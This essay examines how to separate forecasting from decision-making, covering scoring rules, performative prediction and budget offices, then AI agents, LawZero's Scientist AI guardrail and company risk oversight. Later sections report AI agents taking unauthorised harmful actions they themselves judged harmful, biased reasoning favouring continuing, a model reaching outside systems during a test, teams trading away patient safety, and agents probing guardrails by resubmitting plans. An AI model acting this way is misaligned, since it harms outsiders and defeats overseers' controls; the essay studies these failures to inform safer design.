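A forecaster who is paid for improving on an existing forecast may have another reason to steer the decision. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, gives the example of a manager who will hire whichever of two developers is more likely to finish on time. The current forecasts are 60 per cent for the first and 80 per cent for the second. An expert believes the chances are actually 70 and 80. If he says so, the manager hires the second developer and the expert earns nothing, because he didn't change that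 forecast. If he pretends that the second developer is incompetent, the manager hires the first and pays the expert for improving that forecast from 60 to 70.

### Lotteries and shares

Chen and her co-authors repair the incentive by having the decision-maker choose every option with some probability and divide the score by that probability. Say the decision-maker takes the better-looking option nine times in ten and the other one time in ten. An honest forecaster then expects

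0.9 × (0.52 ÷ 0.9) + 0.1 × (0.82 ÷ 0.1) = 1.34.

The probabilities cancel, so she gains nothing by changing which option is more likely to be chosen. If she falsely reports 0.05 for A, her expected score on A now falls from 0.52 to −0.085, which lowers her expected total by 0.605, to 0.735.

The lottery has two drawbacks for the decision-maker. It lowers the chance of success from 0.60 to 0.55, because the worse option is chosen one time in ten. Giving that option a smaller chance reduces this loss but increases the amount the decision-maker might have to pay the forecaster. If B has a 1 per cent chance of being chosen, its score is multiplied by 100, and as that chance approaches zero, the largest possible payment grows without limit. Chen and colleagues proved that the lottery is necessary if every forecast is to have a strict incentive for honesty, because a forecaster can lie without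 penalty about any option that has no chance of being chosen.

A government could hardly decide at random whether to raise taxes. Hudson adds that people often can't commit to taking a terrible option at random, however rarely. The closest practical substitute for a random decision is a randomised pilot, where some towns get the new policy and others don't, so both forecasts can be checked against an outcome. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) lists another option, scoring the forecaster on a proxy or on something that becomes known before the decision.

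*Decision Scoring Rules* (Oesterheld and Conitzer) instead gives the forecaster a share in the decision-maker's results. In the simplest version, she gets 1 if the chosen project succeeds and nothing otherwise. Recommending A then earns her 0.6 on average and recommending B earns 0.1, so she recommends A.

The decision-maker can also learn how likely A is to succeed by selling the forecaster shares at a rising price. Suppose each share pays 1 on success and *m* shares cost m²/2 in total. If A's true probability of success is 0.6, she gains most by buying 0.6 shares, for an expected profit of 0.36 − 0.18 = 0.18. The size of her purchase reveals her forecast. Her best profit under option B would be only 0.005, so she still prefers to recommend A.

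Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that this scheme can strictly reward honesty only about the best option and its expected value. In the earlier central bank example, the committee would learn that holding the interest rate was worth 68, but the forecaster would earn nothing extra for getting the 5 per cent chance of recession right. Any reward for such details tempts her to favour options whose details are easy to predict. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, recover some of the detail by adding a suitably scaled proper score to the reward. If the added score is small relative to the stakes, it should distort only close decisions, where the wrong choice is only slightly worse.

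Shares also undo part of the separation. The decision-maker has to write down the value of every outcome, and the forecaster has to apply those values to make her recommendation. She again has a stake in the result, though it now matches the decision-maker's. That suits a firm hiring a consultant, but it suits the public much less if the decision-maker is a minister who wants to be re-elected, because the forecaster would then share that goal.

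### Forecasts that change what they predict

Besides guiding one decision-maker's choice, a public forecast can change the outcome by changing what thousands of people do. Juan Perdomo and three co-authors introduced the term "performative prediction" for this in 2020, and *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) credits them with the first formal treatment in machine learning. For example, investors who read the Bank of England's forecasts revised the interest-rate expectations on which those forecasts were based.

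Oesterheld and his co-authors give the example of a newspaper whose AI system forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers who see a high number withdraw their money. If the newspaper prints a probability *p*, the true probability becomes

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

An honest forecast p is still correct after everyone has read it, so f(p) = p, where f(p) is the true chance once p is public. The forecasts that meet this condition are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. The middle one is unstable, because a slightly higher forecast would push the true chance higher still. The other two are stable and self-fulfilling, with the bank probably safe at 0.1 and in a panic at 0.9.

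Applying the quadratic rule to their function gives these expected scores.

| Forecast of a run | True chance once people read it | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.84 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.82 |
| 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.62 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

A forecaster gets the highest score by announcing that a run on the bank is certain. This is false, because the bank still has a 5 per cent chance of avoiding one. It is also close to the worst forecast she could publish, since it raises the chance of a run from 10 per cent to 95. She has no wish to harm the bank and no money at stake, but she wants a good score, and a run is easy to predict once her forecast has made it very likely.

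Oesterheld and colleagues proved that when people's reactions to a forecast can change the outcome, no strictly proper scoring rule always rewards honesty. Even when there is exactly one honest forecast, another forecast can score higher. Under fairly mild assumptions about how people react, the best-scoring forecast is almost never exactly honest unless it is 0 or 1. In simulations with five possible outcomes, the best-scoring forecast was on average a straight-line distance of 0.10 from the true probabilities.

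In theory, if there are only two outcomes and the forecaster's influence has a known limit, a scoring rule can bring the forecaster's best report arbitrarily close to honest. But the rule has to penalize the same error far more severely at some probabilities than at others. Oesterheld and his co-authors compare it to paying an expert millions of dollars for accuracy near 2/3 and a few cents near 1/2. They also proved that no proper scoring rule can bring the best report arbitrarily close to honest when there are three or more outcomes.

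The alternative is to stop the forecaster from taking her influence into account. She treats the current chance of a run as fixed, forecasts it, sees how people react, and forecasts again. Starting from 0.30, her forecasts fall to about 0.25, 0.20 and 0.15 and settle at 0.1. Starting from 0.70, they rise slowly to 0.9. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that any learning method whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight ends up at stable forecasts of this sort.

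This makes the forecaster honest, but whether the bank survives then depends on the starting point. Forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 are both accurate and score equally well. Choosing between them is a decision about whether the bank survives rather than a forecast, and a separate forecaster who publishes a single number has to make it.

In other cases no honest forecast exists. Boeken and colleagues describe an epidemic in which officials impose social distancing if the forecast chance of many infections exceeds one half, and distancing always works. A high forecast prevents the infections and a low one lets them happen, so every forecast is wrong. Conditional forecasts solve this by predicting many infections without distancing and few with it. Both predictions stay true whatever officials do, provided that the forecast affects infections only through their decision. But officials will carry out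 only one of the two policies, so, as with options A and B, one prediction can never be checked against an outcome. Boeken and colleagues proved that ordinary proper scores still fail in general to reward honesty in this situation.

Their second remedy is to drop the bonus for predictability and score only the error, the 2(r − p)² in the formula. For a yes-or-no event, an unbiased estimate of that error requires at least two independent outcomes from the same situation. An online shop with thousands of similar customers may be able to get them, but a country gets only one outcome per budget. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) instead adds audits to the model and constructs a simple class of scores that deters manipulation.

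### Setting forecasters against each other

Hudson found a way to get honest conditional forecasts without a lottery. The decision-maker hires two forecasters and pays each one her own score minus her rival's. For each option, the decision-maker believes the more favourable of the two reports, then picks the option that looks best.

In the earlier example, suppose both forecasters understate A's chance of success by reporting 0.05. The decision-maker picks B, and each forecaster's reward, her score minus her rival's, is 0.82 − 0.82 = 0. Either could do better by reporting A's true probability, 0.6. The decision-maker would believe her, choose A, and score both forecasters on it, and she would beat her rival by 2 × (0.05 − 0.6)² = 0.605. Exaggerating a bad option also lowers a forecaster's reward. If she claims that B will succeed with probability 0.9, the decision-maker chooses B and she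 loses to an honest rival by 1.28.

This works because a more predictable option raises both forecasters' scores equally and leaves the difference between them unchanged, so neither has a reason to prefer one option over another. Hudson also proved a converse: any symmetric scheme that reliably gets the best option chosen on the basis of honest reports must be zero-sum, meaning that one forecaster's gain is always another's loss. This kind of honesty is therefore unlikely to arise by accident in a system built to maximise accuracy.

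Hudson tested the idea on small neural networks that forecast the results of eight possible actions for a simulated user. Networks trained for accuracy alone learned to steer the user towards predictable actions. They became very accurate about the chosen action and less accurate about the rest, and the user's results stopped improving early. Networks trained against a rival stayed accurate about all the actions, and the user got better results. Competition also reversed manipulation that a network had already learned.

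The theory assumes that all the forecasters know the same true probabilities. If they know different things, a decision-maker who believes the more favourable report for each option will tend to choose options that someone has overrated. With two forecasters, the decision-maker can average the reports instead and preserve the incentive to be honest, but only if the forecasters share the same knowledge. In Hudson's experiments, which allowed for some disagreement, forecasters remained honest, but the setting was a toy one. A bribe or a political preference would also defeat the scheme by giving a forecaster something to gain besides the difference in scores.

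Economists have studied how to get honest advice without scoring it. In Wolitzky's account, a decision-maker with two advisers can sometimes get the whole truth by threatening to respond to any disagreement between them with an action both would hate. This requires both advisers to have the same exact information, so it fits real forecasting poorly.

A contest that gives a prize only to the top forecaster can discourage honesty, because someone with ordinary information may do best by gambling on an extreme forecast. *WOMAC* (2025) shows that, under certain conditions, contests reward truthful reports if the organiser judges forecasts against the true probabilities. Since nobody knows those probabilities, the paper proposes estimating them from the experts' forecasts.

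### Reputation in place of scores

Public forecasters are rarely rewarded according to a formal score. Their incentives come from their careers and reputations instead, and I found no study that measures how well these encourage honest forecasts. The models above do suggest where these incentives might fail.

Reputation gives a forecaster some of the same incentive to be honest as a proper score. The CBO, for example, has influence only while people believe it. The OBR and the Bank of England publish reviews of their forecast errors and compare those errors with outside forecasters' errors for the same years. That comparison resembles Hudson's difference in scores, because it removes most of the credit for years that were easy to forecast and most of the blame for years that were impossible to forecast.

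But a forecaster's reputation may suffer more when she is wrong alone than when everyone is wrong. Suppose she expects growth of 1 per cent when everyone else says 2. If she publishes 1 and growth is 2, she looks foolish, but if she publishes 2 and growth is 1, nobody singles her out. Under Hudson's rule she would gain as much from being right alone as she would lose from being wrong alone. If newspapers and politicians remember lone failures better than lone successes, she has a reason to stay close to the consensus. The OBR's long optimism about productivity may be an example of this, or it may have been an honest mistake.

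Reputation is also slow to reward accuracy. Hughes resigned from the OBR days after it published a forecast covering the next five years. His successor will have to answer for any errors in the forecast's final year, whereas a gloomy forecast causes trouble with ministers at once. Secure appointments and budgets make that trouble less harmful to the forecaster, but they don't make the reward for accuracy come sooner.

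Who judges the forecaster also affects her incentive to be honest. A central bank economist whose promotion depends on the policymakers she advises must protect her reputation with both them and the public, and the two groups may want different forecasts. Letting a parliament make or veto the appointment changes whom she has to please.

None of this applies to forecasts for options that governments reject. A budget office that was too harsh on every unusual proposal would rarely see one enacted, so its record would look as good as that of the forecaster who disparaged option A. The British, Dutch and American evidence does not show that any budget office has done this, but the usual method of comparing forecasts with outcomes could not detect it. Outsiders can check such forecasts only by examining the reasoning behind them, which requires the office to publish its models and assumptions,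 or by having a second forecaster estimate the same options with the same data.

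## AI predictors and agents: separation inside the system

In most AI agents, one neural network both forecasts consequences and decides what to do, whereas a minister and a budget forecaster are at least different people. An agent is an AI system that works through a task in many steps, using the result of each action to choose the next. Developers first train its network to predict human-written text. Then they use reinforcement learning, which makes the network more likely to repeat whatever it did before it received a reward. The network usually writes out its reasoning before it acts, and that reasoning may include a forecast such as "this change won't harm anyone". Because the same network produces the forecast and the action, rewarding the action can also change its later forecasts.

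Suppose an agent can finish its task by a shortcut that sometimes harms an outsider, and the developer rewards it only for finishing.

| Forecast in the agent's reasoning | Action | Reward if the shortcut is harmless | Reward if it harms someone |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The shortcut is safe" | Takes it | 1 | 1 |
| "The shortcut could harm someone" | Stops | 0 | 0 |

This training strengthens the first forecast whether or not it is true. A proper scoring rule would penalise a false forecast of "safe", but here nobody scores the forecast. The developer can subtract points only for harm that somebody notices. An agent can therefore develop an optimism bias similar to a finance ministry's without anyone intending it.

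### World models, planners and critics

Some AI systems separate forecasting from deciding. In one common design, a world model predicts what would follow each possible action, and a planner searches for the action with the best predicted result. This resembles Svensson's central bank, with the world model as the staff and the planner as the committee. The developer can train the world model on recorded data alone, so that it is not rewarded when the planner succeeds.

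Another design pairs an actor, which chooses actions, with a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow. The critic is a poor substitute for a separate forecaster because it merges probabilities and values into one number. In the earlier central bank example, it would output only the totals, 68 and 66, and someone who worried more about recessions could not work out the probability of a recession from them.

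Even an unbiased world model can mislead a planner. Suppose ten plans each have a 20 per cent chance of failing, and the world model's estimates range evenly from 5 to 35 per cent. The estimates average 20 per cent, but the planner picks the plan with the 5 per cent estimate, which understates the risk by 15 percentage points. Searching through more plans makes this worse, because it turns up larger errors. People who pick the best-looking of several options have the same problem, but an AI planner can compare thousands.

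### LawZero's Scientist AI

LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, wants to build a predictor that has no goals. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and twelve co-authors proposed this predictor, called the Scientist AI, in February 2025, and Bengio founded LawZero to develop it.

In *The Scientist AI*, LawZero's non-technical overview from March 2026, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues argue that an agent is dangerous when it combines intelligence, goals and a wide range of possible actions. The Scientist AI is meant to be highly intelligent but have no goals and few ways to act. They model it on the laws of physics, which predict where an apple will fall but have no preference about the outcome.

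The overview describes a generator that proposes hypotheses and arguments, and a neutral estimator that gives the probability that each statement is true. The design allows the generator to be biased or even misleading, because the estimator judges what it produces. Fornasiere and colleagues compare this to a court that judges the charges the police bring. They also cite proof systems in computer science, where a limited but trusted verifier checks the work of a powerful prover. The comparison with proof systems makes the design look better than it is, because nobody can check a 3 per cent chance of harm line by line, as a verifier can check a proof.

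In July 2026, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues turned the idea into a formal argument in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Their Predictor makes estimates, and their Explainer proposes arguments. Separate code, the scaffold, calls both and decides what to release.

### How the Predictor learns

Training text is full of statements people made for their own reasons. LawZero would therefore label every record as either a fact, such as a measurement or a proven theorem, or a "communication act", which establishes only that somebody said something. If the internet filled with claims that the Earth is flat, the Predictor would learn more about the people making them, not that the Earth is flat.

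The Predictor has to estimate whether each claim is true. The Explainer must always include "the claim is true" among the possible reasons why someone made it. In an example with invented numbers, the chance that growth will reach 2 per cent is 0.3 before somebody forecasts that it will.

| Who makes the forecast | Chance of this forecast if growth will reach 2% | Chance of this forecast if it won't | Probability of 2% growth after the forecast |
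|---|---|---|---|
| Independent council | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.79 |
| Finance ministry that wants to spend | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.39 |

The ministry's forecast raises the probability only slightly, because the ministry would often have made the same forecast anyway. The Predictor can discount the forecast correctly only if its data show how often the ministry exaggerates. The European Commission had trouble judging this when it used governments' figures.

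The target of training is the Bayesian posterior,

P(y | x, D),

which is the probability of a statement *y* in a context *x*, given all the data *D* and a starting assumption that favours simple explanations. The training loss, a measure of error, is zero only if every answer matches this probability. No real system can calculate it exactly, so the Predictor approximates it. LawZero would start from a network with random settings instead of an existing language model, which may already have learned to imitate human goals.

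LawZero also has a training rule, which it calls consequence invariance, that forbids developers to reward, rank or select a version of the Predictor for the effects its answers would have. They train it on a fixed set of past data. If people later act on its forecasts, the results can enter the next dataset as ordinary facts, but developers cannot use them to reward the version that made the forecasts. In the earlier example, training would never reward the Predictor for causing a bank run by announcing one, because training ends before anyone reads the announcement.

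Consequence invariance does not settle which forecast to publish when several would be self-fulfilling, as both 0.1 and 0.9 would be in that example. The March overview suggests choosing without regard to consequences, for instance by taking the forecast that commits to the least about the future. The July paper lets the scaffold choose the safer forecast under explicit rules that people can audit. This is better because it treats the choice as a decision and takes it away from the forecaster.

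### Blocking an action

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) proposes using its Predictor mainly as a guardrail for other companies' AI agents. The designers specify a harm, and the Predictor estimates its probability with and without the agent's action. The scaffold converts both probabilities *p* to log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), and blocks the action if it raises the log-odds by at least a set threshold. Bengio and colleagues define this rule for releasing the Predictor's own answers, but it can also govern an agent's actions if there is a safe alternative.

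The table applies a threshold of 1 to two invented actions.

| | Chance of harm if blocked | Chance of harm if allowed | Rise in log-odds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action A | 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.39 | Blocked |
| Action B | 20% | 30% | 0.54 | Allowed |

The rule blocks the action that adds 0.3 percentage points of risk and allows the one that adds 10, because log-odds are sensitive to proportional changes in small risks. No forecast can settle whether that result is desirable. The designers make part of the decision when they choose the harm, the scale and the threshold, before the Predictor estimates anything.

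In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55 per cent chance that they would. It also estimates a 30 per cent chance that releasing the 55 per cent figure would lead to serious harm, so the scaffold withholds it.

Small risks can also add up. Suppose the threshold is 0.1 and an agent takes 100 actions that each raise the log-odds of harm by 0.05. The guardrail allows each action, but if the effects accumulate, the chance of harm rises from 0.1 per cent to about 13 per cent. The paper therefore sets a second limit for the whole deployment. It has to assume that a guardrail with ideal probabilities would stay within that limit, an assumption it says designers must check for each system.

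The guardrail also has to deal with questions the Predictor cannot answer. Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, argued that with enough data and computing power, people could trust the Predictor's confident answers, though it might answer "unknown" to questions it could have worked out. He would have the guardrail block any action that the Predictor cannot confidently predict to be safe. This is sensible when the harm would be catastrophic, but it could make an agent useless for unfamiliar work.

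### What the theorem proves

The July paper tries to show that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor, meaning one whose use would raise the risk of the specified harm above the overall limit even with the guardrail in place. Its central result is

chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

All possible Predictors can be sorted into groups with about the same training loss. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share within a group. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

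The proof takes a few lines because it just averages over the groups. The result depends on whether C and R are small, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can calculate either directly.

They argue that R is small because serious harm requires many coordinated errors. For example, a Predictor guarding a mental-health chatbot might have to misjudge 100 harmful messages to each of 100 users. If one Predictor in 100 would make any given error, and the errors were independent, only one in 10^20,000 would make them all. That Predictor would also have to stay accurate on other questions, or its loss would rise. The Explainer makes such errors harder still, because training penalises inconsistent probabilities, so a false estimate of harm needs other estimates that support it.

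The argument for a small C is that training does not reward Predictors for causing harm, so it should not favour the rare ones that would.

Bengio's 2025 talk used the game of Go to make the first point. If one move in 100 is good and winning takes 100 good moves, random play wins with probability 10^−200. But programs trained to win find winning moves easily. The rarity of dangerous Predictors is therefore little protection unless training excludes every reward for steering the world.

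The independence calculation is also much too optimistic. A single false belief, such as that flattery never harms anyone, could produce all 10,000 errors in the chatbot example. If one Predictor in a million held that belief, R would be at least one in a million. The theorem does not assume independence, and according to the paper's appendix, dangerous Predictors could be far more common if harmful errors barely affect the loss. The paper also requires training to include many questions about harm, so a mistake this broad should raise the loss, and training should tend to correct it. But training can correct the mistake only if the data contradict it; if the data support it, the ideal posterior will contain it too.

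The theorem therefore concerns honesty much more than accuracy. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor honest if it reports what the evidence implies without trying to influence anyone, and they accept that such a Predictor can be wrong.

### Limits and objections

The paper acknowledges that its guarantees do not stop anyone from building the Predictor into an agent. A short program could query the Predictor for the probabilities of each action's outcomes, multiply each probability by a value set in the program, and take the action with the highest total. A more accurate Predictor would make that agent more capable. The paper also leaves out deliberate misuse, honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, and deployments in which several Predictors interact.

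*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a forum essay on the 2025 proposal, argues that a system with no goals could still give dangerous advice. Asked how to cure cancer, it might recommend building an agent to find the cure. LawZero's guardrail is meant to block such advice, but it would do so only if the designers had included that sort of outcome in their definition of harm. When an audience member asked Bengio who should define harm, he said it should be a social choice, preferably a democratic one.

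The essay also argues that a system that cannot experiment will fall behind those that can, and will struggle to learn causes from correlations. One commenter replied that causes usually come before effects and that people usually describe causes correctly. The author answered that such a system would only be indexing human knowledge.

That answer goes too far, because the training data would include experiments other people had run. Without giving a drug to anyone, a system can learn from a published trial that the drug lowers blood pressure. The objection is stronger for the guardrail's own job, because a new kind of agent will take actions nobody has tried, and there may be no experiments that show what they lead to.

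Another difficulty is that the network might learn things that its output doesn't express. This is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, the "ELK" in the title of Bengio's talk. The July paper claims only a partial solution. When asked which part of the plan was most likely to be hard, Bengio named the risk that the Predictor's terms for things nobody observes directly would drift from their ordinary meanings. A guardrail that assigned a low probability to "harm" would be little use if the word no longer meant harm. He suggested designing tests for such drift.

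The case for the Scientist AI still rests mainly on theory. The paper proposes training many Predictors from different random starting points and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar losses. Finding many would show that R is not small. A search that found none would be only weak evidence that R is small, because it could miss dangerous Predictors that are rare or well hidden. In its March overview, LawZero says it is building the system and testing each component at increasing scale.

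### Forecasts that agents don't act on

Studies of existing agents give some idea of the problem a separate predictor would have to solve. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute recreated in simulation an incident in which an AI model took unauthorised actions against outsiders during a security test. In some runs they let a model continue with its task, and in others they asked it whether the next step would harm real people. Six of the seven models often took the step in situations where, when asked, they said it would harm real people.

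Stronger evidence of harm changed the answers of the model in the original incident, but not its behaviour. An explicit instruction not to proceed stopped it in most runs. Its reasoning contained many bad arguments, and every one that the researchers classed as clearly invalid favoured carrying on. A merely careless forecaster would make some mistakes in the other direction. Anthropic, the model's developer, found similar "biased reasoning" in its own investigation of other incidents.

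Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training for task completion caused this, as in the shortcut example, but they had no access to the training process and call their evidence indirect. The result also depends partly on the question asked. When they asked only whether the person affected was real, just three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions. Some models also suspected they were being tested, which could have changed their behaviour.

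The study still offers some support for separation. When asked directly, the same network often gave a better forecast than the one it used when pursuing a goal, so a developer could ask for the forecast separately and use the answer to decide whether to block the action. However, the model in the incident answered less accurately as it got further into the task. A forecaster may inherit the agent's bias if it receives the agent's whole record, but it may miss the danger if it receives too little. Giving it the raw evidence without the agent's interpretation would be safer.

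### Dividing a job among agents

Dividing the work can also weaken responsibility for the result. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same jobs to a single AI agent and to a team of nine agents, one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. One job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was meant to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up.

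The teams usually gave up more than the single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents'. The gap was about 35 points for the next two models and 5 or less for the other two. In a second job, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, so a small gap on one job did not predict a small gap on the other.

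Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished sepsis program, to notice that it would miss patients, and to fix it when they did notice. Together, these three differences statistically account for 84 per cent of the safety gap on the sepsis job, but much less of the gap on the news job. Srinivasan and colleagues then tried several ways of organising the team. The table compares some of these with the ordinary team, giving the increase in the share of sepsis cases the programs caught, in percentage points.

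| Arrangement | Gain over the ordinary team |
|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 |
| Team with a written safety document | 15.2 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 |
| Team with both a document and a lead | 31.8 |

The group chat's gain is within the margin of error. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help either, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems and could withhold approval. The safety lead was one of the programmers, was responsible for the whole program, and could change any file.

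This result suggests that separation alone is not enough. The reviewers were separate from the programmers they checked but made little difference, while the lead both judged the danger and had the power to act on it. When the task was writing consulting proposals, an ethics lead outside the normal chain of command also helped. That lead was more independent than the reviewers, but it too had authority over the team. The CBO manages without such authority partly because journalists and voters pay attention to its forecasts. An AI reviewer inside a team has no such audience, so it may need some authority of its own.

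The study covers only Anthropic's Claude models, and the explanation relies on transcripts labelled by another Claude model. It also did not test a separate forecaster, which would estimate what each option would lead to rather than look for faults in finished work, as a reviewer does.

### Two copies of one model

The reviewers ran on the same model as the programmers, so they may have missed the same faults. A developer can easily create a separate checker by running a second copy of the agent's model with different instructions. This is functional separation, but both copies learned from the same data and have the same gaps in their knowledge.

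Suppose the agent and its checker each mistake a harmful action for a safe one with probability *m*, and their mistakes have a correlation of *r*. The probability that both make the mistake is

m² + r × m(1 − m).

If an agent and the predictor that checks it each miss 10 per cent of harmful actions, and their errors are unrelated, 1 per cent of harmful actions get past both. With a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, 5.5 per cent do. If they always make the same mistakes, 10 per cent get past both, and the predictor catches nothing that the agent missed.

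The Scientist AI would use the same Predictor to answer a question and to judge whether the answer is dangerous, so if the Predictor has not learned about a hazard, the guardrail will miss it too. Separate institutions can also share errors, as the Bank of England and private forecasters did when they made nearly identical errors in forecasting inflation. A checker from another AI company may likewise share many of the agent's errors if both companies trained their models on much the same text.

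A second copy can still help reduce slant because it has no half-finished task, and the AI Security Institute's results suggest that a model often judges harm better when it only has to answer a question. A second copy is therefore more likely to improve honesty than accuracy. To test this, researchers could give the same tasks to one model that forecasts and acts, to two copies of that model, and to a predictor and an actor trained separately. They could then score the forecasts for bias and mean squared error and record how much harm each arrangement caused. Neither of the two studies of working agents made this comparison.

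### Which institutional lessons carry over

Secure appointments and budgets could matter for the people who choose the Predictor's data, train it and set its threshold, because any of them could slant the result. They would do nothing for the Predictor, which has no career to protect. A Predictor trained by an agent's own developer is in a similar position to the Fed's staff, who may forecast honestly but work for the institution that decides.

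AI developers should be able to check forecasts more easily than governments can, because governments can't test the policies they reject. Developers can run a blocked action in a simulation hundreds of times and compare the results with the Predictor's estimate. This could show that a guardrail is too strict, a kind of error that is hard to detect in a budget office, although the test is only as reliable as the simulation.

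Agents will probably learn to work around a threshold, as ministers did when they designed policies to suit the OBR's forecast, and an agent can do this much faster. If a guardrail wrongly allows a harmful plan 1 per cent of the time, and an agent submits 100 versions on which the guardrail's errors are unrelated, the chance that at least one gets through is 63 per cent. Any system that keeps trying until something works will have this effect, even without intending to. A guardrail should therefore take account of earlier attempts when it judges a new one. Bengio also wants developers to design agents that don't exploit the guardrail's weaknesses, so a separate predictor does not remove the need to make the agent itself safe.

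Whoever sets the threshold decides how much risk other people will bear. An agent's developer has a stake in that choice because every blocked action makes its product less useful. The developer could leave the Predictor's probabilities unchanged and raise the threshold until customers stop complaining. The system would then block fewer harmful actions.

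## AI oversight: who assesses a model's risks and who decides

As of late 2026, a company's own staff usually forecast what harm a new AI model could do or help people do before its release, and the company's executives decide how to respond, much as finance ministries once forecast growth for their own budgets. The executives have a large stake in the forecast. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 after concluding that it did not reach the company's threshold for helping people develop new biological weapons. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that ten days later Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time, raising more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion.

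### Inside the companies

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's own experts assess the dangers of its models and draft a Risk Report every three to six months. Colleagues look for weaknesses in the draft, and Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders to comment as well. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy's implementation, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead with the models. They then report their decisions to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the directors.

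The same two people therefore approve the forecast and make the decision. The board and the Trust have to approve a Risk Report only when Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway. The extra check makes sense there because any company afraid of falling behind will find that argument attractive.

At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. Under the company's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), its leadership can accept or reject the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. In May, OpenAI (2026) added the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets Californian and European law and sorts most dangers into three tiers. In biology, for example, a second-tier model could help a novice make a known weapon, and a third-tier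 model could help an expert develop a new one. If OpenAI accepts the risk that remains after safeguards, it records its reasons and what could change its decision. It may consult outside experts but does not have to.

A model can also do harm before its release. In August 2026 OpenAI paused its largest planned training run of one kind after an unreleased model reached outside systems during a test, and said it was rewriting its safety rules (eWeek, *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, 2026). OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier training run of this kind. Ideally these would be safety cases, the evidence-based arguments used in aviation and nuclear power, but OpenAI calls that an aspiration. OpenAI's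 *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, divides a model's life into research, staff use and public release, with a review before each move to the next stage.

Under the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, staff test whether a model has reached a "critical capability level". If it has, they write a safety case, which a governance body inside the company must find adequate before release.

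All three companies have functional separation at most, because the assessors work for the people who decide. But in-house assessors do sometimes report findings that complicate a release. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that a new model was the first to meet the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking. With the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human guidance. OpenAI had to add stronger safeguards as a result.

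Two weeks later the Midas Project, a watchdog, accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had promised, including one on losing control of its models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). A company that is candid about one danger can still be late or silent about another, and outsiders can't tell from the published assessments what the missing ones would contain.

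### Mythos 5.2 and the biology threshold

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one, CB-1, if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical education make a known weapon. The higher one, CB-2, concerns new weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. A model crosses this threshold if a well-funded team could use the model instead of one of the few hundred specialists in the world whose skills the team would otherwise need.

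Anthropic judged that Mythos 5, released in June 2026, was below the CB-2 threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September, Anthropic reached the same verdict on Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty" in its *System Card* (2026), the document of test results that accompanies a release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, said that this model still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold.

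Anthropic had people work on two scenarios with help from Mythos 5.2, one involving viruses that infect bacteria and the other rare earths. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main results. Graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2. But no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model cited papers that were only superficially relevant and presented small variations on existing work as new ideas.

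The model saved far more time than its predecessor, but it still lacked a specialist's judgment, which is what the CB-2 threshold concerns. Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold, and Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, agreed. He thought the improvement was modest and unlikely to have taken the model past it.

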